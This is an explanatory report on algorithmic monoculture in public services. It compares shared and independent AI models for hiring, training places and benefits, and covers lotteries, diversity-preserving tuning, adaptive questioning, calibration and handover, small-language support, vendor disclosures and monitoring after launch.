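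Whether a group fares worse under one shared algorithm or a mixture depends on the algorithms available. If every algorithm ranks some group last, sharing any one of them shuts that group out. If none does, a shared algorithm cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident.

A single algorithm is also easier to inspect and correct. If an investigator finds that a shared list ranks carers too low, she knows why carers aren't getting jobs. With many lists, the outcome also depends on how the lists interact and which firm hires first, so she might find nothing wrong with any one of them.

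This reply limits what the evidence from hiring can show. Bommasani and colleagues counted people whom a screening tool never recommended, while Kim and colleagues simulated hiring and counted people who got no interview. Kim and colleagues note that their measure does not account for each applicant being able to take only one job. Sharing a model could therefore leave more people without an interview but no more people without work.

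In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model who gains and loses when many firms compete for applicants. Each firm sees a score equal to the applicant's true value plus random error, and the total number of places is fixed. When firms evaluate separately, an applicant gets an offer if her best score passes the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the best score becomes a very reliable guide to true value, so the market hires almost only the strongest applicants. When firms share an evaluation, each applicant has only one score, and adding firms does not reduce its error.

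That result depends on very large errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that if large errors are common enough, the best score mostly reflects luck, and with many firms everyone has the same chance of a job.

Other findings favour sharing. In the model, an applicant who passes the shared evaluation gets an offer from every firm and can take her favourite. When firms evaluate separately, more applicants have to settle for a lower choice.

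Sharing also takes away the advantage of applying widely. If evaluations are independent, an applicant with a 20% chance of passing each one has a 36% chance of at least one offer from two applications and an 89% chance from ten. With a shared evaluation, her chance stays at 20% however many times she applies. This matters for fairness because people with more money or help tend to apply more often. Peng and Garg cite figures for American college admissions in which students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

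### Services with a fixed number of places

The reply also applies well to social housing. If 400 households want 100 homes, 300 will go without, whether councils use one model or several. A household that can join only one council's list loses no further chances when other councils use the same model. The model can still do harm by giving homes to people who need them less. Counting the people refused everywhere would not reveal this, so a tester should compare the needs of the households that got homes with the needs of those that did not.

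The reply is weaker when one person can take several places. Suppose 100 jobseekers want places on three training courses, each with 25 places. If nobody may take more than one course, 25 people get no place, however the agencies choose. If people may take all three, a shared ranking gives every place to the same 25 people and leaves 75 with nothing. Three independent random draws would leave about 42 with nothing.

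Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for film awards, since every jury can choose the same actor. An agency could avoid the problem by limiting each person to one course until everyone has had a chance, which may be easier than buying three models.

The objection they find most compelling is that a shared model limits what can be learned. If every office uses one model to choose people for training, and it never picks those returning to work after years as carers, nobody finds out whether training would have helped them. Different models would probably choose different people and so produce more evidence. In the paper's simulations of repeated hiring, separate models did better than a single model of similar quality. A shared model that pooled all their information did better still, though building one may cost as much as building the separate models.

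The paper also assumes that competition will limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people its rivals overlook. Public agencies rarely have that incentive. To find out whether its model overlooks carers, a training agency will probably have to deliberately offer some of them places.

### Benefits owed to everyone who qualifies

In one hypothetical case that matters a great deal here, every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. An applicant would then be more likely to get a job if the firms used different algorithms, because she would have several chances to pass. Hedden and Raghavan dismiss this case for hiring because it assumes that using more algorithms creates more jobs.

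Entitlements fit the threshold case, because correcting a wrong refusal adds an award without taking one from another claimant. Hedden and Raghavan do not discuss benefits, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work, so this is an inference from their argument, though it follows directly from how entitlements work.

A carer might ask two chatbots about the same benefit and apply if either says she may qualify. If each chatbot wrongly says no to 10% of eligible people and their errors are independent, only 1% will hear "no" twice and give up. That share rises to 10% if both chatbots use the same model and make the same mistakes. Models from different companies also share many errors, so in practice using two would help less than the 1% figure suggests.

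Independent models also give ineligible people more chances to be wrongly told they qualify. If two chatbots each wrongly say yes to 10% of ineligible people, 19% will hear at least one wrong yes when the chatbots use independent models, compared with 10% when they share one. When the chatbot only gives advice, a wrong yes usually leads to a wasted application, which is much less serious than losing a benefit. If the model makes the award itself, a wrong yes could leave the person with a debt to repay.

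A second model also helps only people who consult both. A carer with little free time is less likely to do that than someone with an adviser, so offering different models could widen the gap between them, much as separate evaluations favour people who can send more applications.

Benefits decisions also have a different moral starting point. Creel and Hellman limit their argument to decisions without set criteria, and they accept that other rights can create a duty to be accurate, as in criminal justice. Benefits law sets criteria, so a single mistaken refusal wrongs an eligible carer, even if every other agency gives her the right answer.

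### Three benefits from three agencies

A correct answer from the tax office about childcare does not make up for a wrong refusal of Carer's Allowance, because one benefit does not replace the other. If three agencies handle different benefits, sharing a model concentrates the harm on fewer people without changing the average number of wrong refusals.

To see this, take 1,000 people who each qualify for one benefit at each of three agencies. Every agency wrongly refuses 10% of them. That makes 300 wrong refusals, or 0.3 per person, in both columns of this table:

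| Wrong refusals | People, if errors are independent | People, if all errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

Sharing one model cuts the number of people wrongly refused at least one benefit from 271 to 100, but those 100 people lose all three benefits. A tester who reported only the homogenization ratio would make the shared model look 100 times worse, while one who reported only the number of people wrongly refused would make it look much better.

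Which column is worse depends on whether a person's third refusal does more harm than their first. A household might cover one missing payment from savings but fall behind on the rent after losing three. If every refusal does 1 unit of harm, the total is 300 in both columns. If a person's second refusal adds 2 units and their third adds 3, the total is 330 with independent errors and 600 with shared ones.

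Each further refusal may instead add less harm than the last, for example if a family loses its home after the first. If the second refusal adds 0.5 units of harm and the third adds 0.25, independent errors cause 285 units in total and shared errors cause 175. For people with few savings, it seems more likely that each refusal adds more harm than the last, in which case concentrating refusals on the same people is worse. Agencies could check which pattern holds by comparing rent arrears among people who wrongly lost one, two or three benefits.

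The answer also depends on whether appeals work. If people successfully appeal 10% of wrong refusals, and each appeal corrects only that refusal, 30 of the 300 decisions are reversed under either arrangement. But a shared model gives the agencies a reason to treat one successful appeal as evidence about the other two decisions. If each refusal has an independent 10% chance of a successful appeal, about 27 of the 100 people will win at least one. Reviewing all three decisions for those people would correct about 81 refusals. The agencies could then look for other people in the same circumstances who never appealed.

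Sharing could also discourage appeals, because a carer who gets three matching refusals may conclude that she doesn't qualify. In this example, joint reviews would still correct at least 30 refusals as long as about 3.5% of refusals led to a successful appeal. They would correct far fewer refusals if the officials deciding appeals relied on the same model, which might repeat its mistake.

### Consistency and equal treatment

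Governments also have a good reason to share a model. Two carers with the same circumstances should get the same answer, wherever they ask. Creel and Hellman doubt that a private employer owes applicants this kind of consistency, but an agency applying the law does owe it. Contradictory answers also create extra work for carers. If the tax office says that a payment counts as income and the benefits agency says it does not, the carer has to find out who is right.

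Consistency is worth much less when the shared answer is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will disagree in 18% of cases. At least one of them is wrong in 19%, so checking every disagreement would uncover nearly all the cases with an error. If two agencies share one of these models, they never disagree, but both give one person in ten the wrong answer. An agency that shares a model for consistency therefore needs another way to find the model's mistakes.

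Agencies may also share a model without having chosen it for consistency. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) describes how developers pick popular models out of habit, convenience or a lack of alternatives, which makes their systems behave alike. An agency that says it shares a model to treat people equally should be able to show that similar people get the same correct answer.

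### Choosing by lottery

Critics of monoculture often recommend adding randomness. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom ten are qualified. One model misses only Juan, and another equally accurate model misses only Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never makes a shortlist. Picking one of the two models at random for each decision gives Juan and Alice both a chance without reducing accuracy.

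Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend this to goods such as medical treatment and job training. They build on the philosopher John Broome's distinction between claims and rights. Claims compete with one another. If two patients need the same kidney and their chances of survival are 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it, although her claim is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives both a chance.

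The idea is less attractive when the chances are 99% and 1%. They therefore suggest giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and allocating the rest by lottery among people near the cutoff.

Such a lottery can reduce the expected benefit only slightly. In one of their simulations, a lottery that lowered the expected benefit by 2% cut the share of people whom every decision-maker turned down by more than 20%. They also tested the idea on Swiss data about unemployed people, using a model to choose who should get help finding work. When they drew lots for half the places among people near the cutoff, the share of places going to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year fell by just 0.8%. The model's ranking was not very precise even without the lottery, since only about 63% of the people it selected stayed unemployed that long.

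The 20% reduction depends on people being able to win places from several decision-makers, as in the example of the three training courses. If each person can hold only one place and agencies fill every place, a lottery changes who misses out but not how many people do.

Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness calls for a lottery when people have unequal claims. Fairness may instead require giving the place to the person with the strongest claim. They add that even if two people's ideal chances were 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% would come closer to that ideal than giving them 50% each.

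The public may also object to choosing between models at random. People surveyed for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) strongly disliked this approach and were more comfortable with using a more complex model. The paper suggests that people may accept ordinary lotteries but expect a machine to be able to learn the best answer. It proposes testing whether explaining how models make mistakes would change their minds.

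An agency can reasonably defend drawing lots on the grounds that its model cannot distinguish between people near the cutoff. That defence is strongest if the agency publishes the method in advance and limits the lottery to close cases. It is much weaker if the outcome varies by accident, such as when the result depends on which model the service was using the day someone asked.

None of this justifies awarding entitlements by lottery. In Broome's terms, someone who qualifies for a benefit has a right to it, and a chance of receiving it does not satisfy that right. Similarly, Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant separately.

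Agencies could still choose at random which of several equally accurate models handles each benefit claim. In the example of the three benefits, this would spread the 300 wrong refusals over more people, which would help if repeated refusals do the most damage. But it would not reduce the number of wrong refusals, and two carers with identical circumstances could get different answers from the same agency.

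## Choosing remedies for the model and the service

To give fewer wrong answers, an agency has to change whatever is causing them. Better tuning could have corrected at most 12 of the 40 wrong answers to carers in the earlier example. The test results should therefore decide which remedy to try:

| What the tests found | Remedies to try | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| One outlook on open questions | Different tuning | The model's developer |
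| | A prompt that requests several answers | Anyone |
| Wrong answers for atypical cases | Follow-up questions, better use of guidance, handover to staff | The agency |
| Worse answers in one language | Further training, translation, interpreters | The developer or the agency |
| Several agencies failing the same people | Different models and data, independent human review | The agencies together |

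### Tuning that keeps more than one outlook

Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the usual KL penalty into two parts. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the tuned model's answers are under the base model. Entropy measures how widely the tuned model spreads its probability. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so ordinary tuning controls both with one weight, β. The new method gives entropy a weight of its own, written here as γ:

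average reward + γ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

With two possible answers, the best solution is

tuned odds = (base odds)^(β/γ) × (raters' odds)^(1/γ)

Setting γ equal to β gives the ordinary tuning formula. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and the base model is equally likely to give either answer. At γ = 0.1, the tuned model gives A 98% of the time. That falls to 88% at 0.2, 69% at 0.5, and 60% at 1, which matches the raters.

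Slocum and colleagues compared their method with the simpler option of tuning a model by DPO and then raising its temperature. They plotted three measures of variety against three measures of quality, and their method gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations. On the hardest school mathematics problems, it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Quality still fell at high settings of γ, and ordinary DPO remained better on easier problems. The method therefore suits a model that suggests objections to a planning proposal better than one that explains who qualifies for childcare.

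Soft Preference Learning controls the amount of variety but not which outlooks survive. Dierking and colleagues propose a method that does, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target mix of outlooks, and training penalizes the model for departing from it:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model) − λ × (KL divergence of the model's mix of outlooks from the target)

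For a single question, they prove that the best solution lies between the mix that ordinary tuning would produce and the target:

share of each outlook ∝ (share under ordinary tuning)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w, where w = λ / (λ + β)

If ordinary tuning gives a 98/2 split and the target is 60/40, setting λ equal to β produces about 90/10, and setting it to nine times β produces about 68/32. Within each outlook, answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary tuning gave them, so the method does not bring back badly written answers for the sake of variety.

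In practice, the method is looser than its mathematical definition. One AI model decides which questions raise the issue, and another rates several answers to each on a scale between two opposing outlooks. Training then pools the ratings from all those questions and compares them with the target. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues argue that the mix across all relevant questions is what matters in use, but a council officer asking about one plan could still get only one view. The evidence so far comes from two trials with a small Llama model, in which the mix moved closer to its target while training rewarded a particular outlook on a different issue.

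A model may also have lost the ability to adopt another outlook on request. The recognition training described earlier restored that ability and left the default answers largely unchanged, so a developer could use it without giving up a default it had chosen deliberately. Dierking and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from the similar wording of the training and test prompts. A version of this training for benefits would show the model a carer's case with two replies and ask which one follows the rules. It would need its own test on freely worded questions.

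### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five answers with a probability for each, and can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%, for example. A tuned model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, but its most typical reply to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is a varied set.

Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. In tests on one 70-billion-parameter model after DPO, poems kept 24% of the base model's variety with ordinary requests and 67% with verbalized sampling. People also rated pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with ordinary requests and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Asking for several jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so the list accounted for most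 of the gain. Probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90 with ordinary requests, 2.07 with a list alone and 2.39 with verbalized sampling.

The drawbacks are some loss of quality, mainly in smaller models, and more text to read. For the council officer, these are minor compared with the benefit of seeing objections that the default answer would have left out.

Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling on questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state". It covered more of the valid answers, and nearly all its answers were still correct. But there is only one right answer when a couple asks whether they qualify for free childcare.

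The stated probabilities would not help the couple choose. When a model listed the states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A reply that gave "not eligible" 92% and "eligible" 8% might likewise reflect what web pages usually say, not the couple's own circumstances. A benefits service can make better use of the method internally, by having the model list circumstances that would change its answer and then asking the person about them.

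### Learning to ask the right question

A model trained to ask questions can learn to ask a typical set of them, just as it can learn to give typical answers. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, trained a model to ask five questions about how a person wanted something explained. They rewarded it only for how well the final explanation suited that person.

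On one medical problem, the trained model asked the same first three questions of all eight simulated users, who included a violin maker, a teacher, an engineer and a doctor. The questions were about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors. According to the paper's list of the users' preferences, only one, an inspector, cared about any of these. The violin maker wanted symptoms grouped into patterns and a pace he could control. He answered four of the model's five questions by saying he had no strong preference, but the model did not adapt. Because the reward came only at the end, it was hard to tell during training which questions had helped, and the model learned a sequence that did tolerably well on average.

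Their alternative, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. Someone who dislikes a conversational tone, for example, often wants formal definitions. CAPE updates its estimate of the person's preferences after every reply and uses it to choose the next question. The table shows how well the final explanations suited people, where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the person's preferences:

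| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questioner | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| No questions, average preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Asking no questions and assuming average preferences worked better than the trained questioner on three of the four sets of problems. CAPE did better still, but it beat asking nothing by only about five points. It did about as well when it chose its questions at random. Most of its advantage came from using a few replies to infer preferences it had not asked about.

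That kind of inference is reasonable for choosing how to explain something but dangerous for working out benefits. A service that infers from a couple's other replies that they probably don't receive Carer's Allowance is again assuming the ordinary case. The study also used simulated users with preferences about explanations, so it does not show how well either method would uncover facts about eligibility. An agency should borrow the idea of adapting each question to the last reply, but take the list of relevant facts from the rules and get each fact from the person.

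Information theory can help to order the questions. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. If 8% of couples with one earner receive Carer's Allowance, and that alone decides whether they qualify, the uncertainty is about 0.40 bits. Asking about Carer's Allowance removes all of it. A question about whether they rent their home might divide couples more evenly, but it removes none of the uncertainty, because renting doesn't affect whether they qualify.

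This measure is also biased against rare cases. A question about a circumstance that changes the answer for one couple in 1,000 provides only about 0.01 bits of information, so it would come near the end of any list. The agency can give more weight to questions where a mistake would do serious harm, or combine rare circumstances in one question. If ten circumstances each apply to a different 1% of people, one question that lists all ten is relevant to 10% of people.

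Follow-up questions can also introduce errors. Bose and colleagues trained another version to talk more naturally, and it began its questions with "You mentioned" followed by things the user had never said. The simulated users went along with these claims. Bose and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 29% of leading models' attempts to ask about preferences led to answers that suited people worse than a generic one. A benefits service could refuse someone because it wrongly recalls that they work full time. The agency should check that every personal fact the service relies on appears in the person's own messages, and show people those facts before giving an answer.

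### Official text, admitting ignorance and handing over

Answers based on official guidance can still leave out an exception. One remedy is to link each stored rule to its exceptions, so that a search that finds the rule also returns them. A separate check can then compare the draft reply with a list of exceptions that the reply must mention or rule out. Specialists have to write that list and update it when the law changes, and some replies will be longer.

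When the guidance does not settle a case, the service should admit that it doesn't know. A simple rule is to hand a question to a member of staff when

chance of a wrong answer × harm from a wrong answer > cost of handing over

If wrongly telling someone they don't qualify does ten times as much harm as making them wait for an adviser, the service should refer any refusal with more than a 10% chance of being wrong to an adviser.

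This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. On two multiple-choice tests, Slocum and colleagues found that DPO left a model less well calibrated than its base version, while Soft Preference Learning at moderate settings made it better calibrated than the base version, with similar accuracy. Soft Preference Learning may therefore still help a benefits service by making it easier to tell when the model is unsure.

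A model can be well calibrated on average and still serve one group badly. Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 950 are right. If 40 answers went to carers and only 20 of those were right, its confidence would be accurate overall but far too high for carers. A confidence threshold would not send any of them to an adviser. The service also needs fixed rules that refer people to an adviser however confident the model is, such as when two passages of guidance conflict or when there is any mention of a circumstance that caseworkers have marked as difficult.

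Handover takes staff time. If GOV.UK Chat had passed on 5% of the roughly 15,000 questions from its first weeks, advisers would have had about 750 more conversations. The adviser should receive the conversation, with the person's consent, so the person does not have to start again. The agency should count a handover as successful only when the person reaches someone, because a phone number that nobody answers leaves them without help.

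### Training and translating for small languages

The right remedy for a small language depends partly on how much text exists in it. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, set out a scheme whose name stands for "Bring Your Own Language". It sorts languages by the number of words in a cleaned collection of web text:

| Words available | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 million | Translate into English and back |
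| 5 million to 2 billion | Train an existing model further on the language |
| More than 2 billion | Fine-tune an existing model |

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, tried further training on Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori. They trained the base version of Google's Gemma 3 on equal parts real text in the language, text machine-translated from English, and English text, then fine-tuned it on example questions and answers.

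This made the model much better at Chichewa but worse at many other languages and on safety tests. To repair the damage, they combined its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with those of Google's own assistant:

merged model = base + a × (Google's assistant − base) + b × (new language model − base)

Setting a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 gave the best balance between Chichewa and English. On one English toxicity test, where higher is better, the smaller Chichewa model scored 42 before merging and 78 after, close to the 81 scored by Google's assistant.

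The table gives average scores over 12 sets of test questions:

| Model | Chichewa | Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 49.9 | 45.5 |
| 12 billion parameters after BYOL | 55.5 | 52.3 |

Zamir and colleagues therefore got more from further training than from using a model more than twice the size. But they machine-translated ten of the test sets, which may favour a model that learned partly from machine-translated text. On a professionally translated test, the 12-billion-parameter model still gained 11 points in Chichewa and 9 in Māori, though the larger Gemma stayed slightly ahead in Māori. An average of 55 is also too low for a benefits service to rely on without good guidance and human checks.

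There was too little text in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, for further training, so Zamir and colleagues built a translator using parliamentary records, news articles, children's books and machine-translated text. Leading models' accuracy fell by over 50% when test questions were in Inuktitut instead of English. Translating the questions into English before giving them to the models raised accuracy by between 11.5% and 14.6%, recovering only part of the loss.

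The questions were multiple-choice, so the test didn't require translating answers back into Inuktitut, which is probably harder than translating into English. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, the new translator scored 33 into English and 16 into Inuktitut, though scores for different languages are only roughly comparable. A benefits service needs translation in both directions, so it should test the replies as well as the questions.

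Formal text may also be a poor guide to how people talk. Fendji (2026), in *Towards Model as a Library*, cites a test in which models adapted to the BBC's version of West African Pidgin lost about 24 points of translation quality on everyday Nigerian Pidgin. Fendji instead proposes a small speech model that recognises only a fixed list of words. Local speakers record each word perhaps five to ten times. The model compares a spoken reply with those recordings and picks the closest match, or reports no match if none is close enough. It would run on an ordinary phone without an internet connection.

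Such a model cannot explain a rule, but a service could use it to ask everyone the questions on an eligibility form aloud, in their own language. Fendji presents a design without a working system or accuracy results, and does not settle how it would handle large numbers, such as an income. The model could not invent a reply, but it could still mistake a yes for a no, so the service should read each answer back.

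Human interpreters remain the safest choice when a mistake could make someone lose their income and no tested system exists in their language. They can notice that a question makes no sense for a particular household and ask what the person means. Interpreters take time to arrange and the agency pays for every conversation, so it makes sense to save them for cases that need judgement. Human translators can prepare approved answers to common questions, including the exceptions, for the chatbot to show instead of translating a new reply each time.

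### Reducing failures that agencies share

Buying from several vendors helps less than it seems to, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way this can happen. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain circumstance, and every vendor trains its model on the same 1,000 past cases. There is a 37% chance that those cases include nobody with that circumstance. All the models may then be wrong about such people, however many vendors there are.

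Increasing the data to about 4,600 cases would reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, and about 9,200 cases would reduce it to 0.01%. An agency that knows about the circumstance can do better by deliberately adding examples of it.

Their paper also studies how to train several models so that they rarely all fail the same person. The simplest method is to train each model on separate data, which makes their errors about any one person independent.

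But dividing a fixed amount of data can make each model less accurate. Suppose three organisations could share one model that is wrong about someone 10% of the time, or each use a model trained on a third of the data that is wrong 20% of the time. If the separate models' errors are independent, splitting the data cuts the chance that all three organisations get the person wrong from 10% to 0.8%, but doubles the average number of wrong answers. That trade is good for someone who needs only one of several banks to approve a loan, the case Cohen and colleagues have in mind. But a carer who needs a different benefit from each of three agencies would expect 0.6 wrong answers instead of 0.3.

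Another method trains several models on the same data, each with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. This is sure to help only if the training method is replicable, meaning that a given seed nearly always leads to the same prediction about a person, whichever sample of data the model learned from. If q is the chance that one model is wrong about the person and ρ is the chance that two samples lead to different predictions, then the chance that k models all fail is at most

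(2q + √ρ)^k

This limit holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples. With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three models, the limit is 0.8% for at least 90% of samples. Making training this replicable can take a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data unless there is another reason to want replicability. Their proofs cover models that sort cases into two categories. Agencies that use such models to select claims for checking could apply these results, but the proofs do not show how to make chatbots' written answers fail independently.

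A separate human review route can catch errors that all the models share. The reviewer should work from the law and the person's own account, and write down an answer before seeing the chatbot's. Some cases should come from a random sample, because people who have heard the same wrong answer from three agencies may not appeal. When a reviewer finds an error, the other agencies should receive the case with personal information removed and test it on their own services.

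### What suppliers report and what contracts should require

Vendors' reports rarely contain enough evidence for an agency to choose among these remedies. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, publishes a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors, and more than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

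Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without a figure. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor reported results on public test data. The researchers also gave 22 FactSheets the lowest score for training data disclosure. For example, a statement that the vendor had collected the data by "proprietary methods" received this score.

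Vendors were better at explaining what their products were for, with 16 getting the top score. This fits the interviews by Kuehnert and colleagues, in which they heard that many vendors see FactSheets as a chance to attract customers. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. One vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70% to 90% reduction in the time staff spent writing reports. That figure matters to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

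The researchers still see FactSheets as a useful way to start a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An agency could ask who does the reviewing, how many outputs they see and how often they change one. It should then put what it needs into the contract:

| Contract term | Reason |
|---|---|
| The agency runs its own private test before buying and after each update | The supplier cannot prepare the model for the questions |
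| The supplier reports results by circumstance and language, with the number of questions | An average can hide a failing group |
| The supplier gives notice of changes to the model, instructions or search, and keeps the old version available | The agency can compare versions and switch back |
| The agency can examine conversation records under privacy safeguards | Staff can trace an error and contact the people it affected |
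| Each language and tested group has a minimum accuracy, below which questions go to staff | A poor service does not continue while the supplier looks for a fix |
| The agency may share failed test cases with other agencies | Others can look for the same error |

The contract should also forbid the supplier from training on the private test questions, and the agency should regularly replace some of them in case they leak. Payment terms matter too, because a supplier paid more for each conversation that ends without involving staff has a reason to discourage handovers, even when the person needs one.

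### Warning signs after launch

A model update can improve the average and harm a minority. Suppose an agency runs the same 600 test questions before and after an update, with these invented results:

| Test questions (200 in each group) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases in English | 184 (92%) | 190 (95%) |
| Carers in English | 176 (88%) | 158 (79%) |
| Ordinary cases in Somali | 150 (75%) | 152 (76%) |

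If carers ask 2% of real questions and Somali speakers 1%, overall accuracy rises from about 92% to 94%, and a dashboard with only the average will show an improvement. Suppose the new version gets 26 of the carers' questions wrong that the old version got right, and 8 right that the old version got wrong. Accuracy for carers then falls by 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agency should return to the old version for carers' questions while it looks for the cause.

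Tracking abandoned enquiries can uncover harm that accuracy figures don't measure. Suppose 1,000 carers start a conversation each month. At first, 100 leave before getting an answer, and 700 of the other 900 get a correct one. The agency then adds several follow-up questions. Now 300 leave early, and 630 of the remaining 700 get a correct answer. Accuracy has risen from 78% to 90%, but 70 fewer carers get the right answer. If abandonment has risen only among carers, the new questions are the likely cause. If it has risen similarly among all users, the app may have become slow.

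Appeals are harder to interpret, because a low number can mean that decisions are good or that people have given up. These invented figures are for an agency that uses a model to help decide claims:

| | English speakers | Somali speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals appealed | 500 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Appeals won | 100 (20%) | 7 (70%) |
| Errors in 200 randomly chosen refusals without an appeal | 6 (3%) | 24 (12%) |

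Somali speakers appeal much less often, which could hide wrong refusals, since 7 of their 10 appeals succeeded. Ten appeals are too few to prove much, and the confidence interval for that 70% success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The random review gives stronger evidence, suggesting that about 119 of the 990 Somali speakers who did not appeal were wrongly refused, compared with the 7 who won their appeals. An agency whose chatbot only gives advice has no formal refusals to review, but it can ask users for permission to follow up, then check a sample of those who were told they did not qualify.

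Other problems leave different traces in the data:

| Warning sign | Possible problem | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot lists the same few objections to every plan | Narrowed outlook | Objections that residents actually made |
| Everyone gets the same follow-up questions, and the replies rarely change the answer | A fixed script | Test cases that differ in one decisive fact |
| Somali speakers request many interpreters but rarely use the chatbot | People have given up on it or never heard of it | Interviews with Somali speakers |
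| Handovers rise, but few people reach an adviser | Too few staff | Waiting times by language and time of day |
| Several agencies get the same test cases wrong | A shared model or shared guidance | The same cases with another model, then with corrected guidance |

Breakdowns by group will miss carers who never say that they are carers. Their conversations look routine, so a reviewer cannot distinguish a wrong answer to a carer from a right answer to someone else. To find these carers, the agency can phone a random sample of consenting people whose enquiries seemed routine and ask about circumstances that the chatbot didn't ask about.
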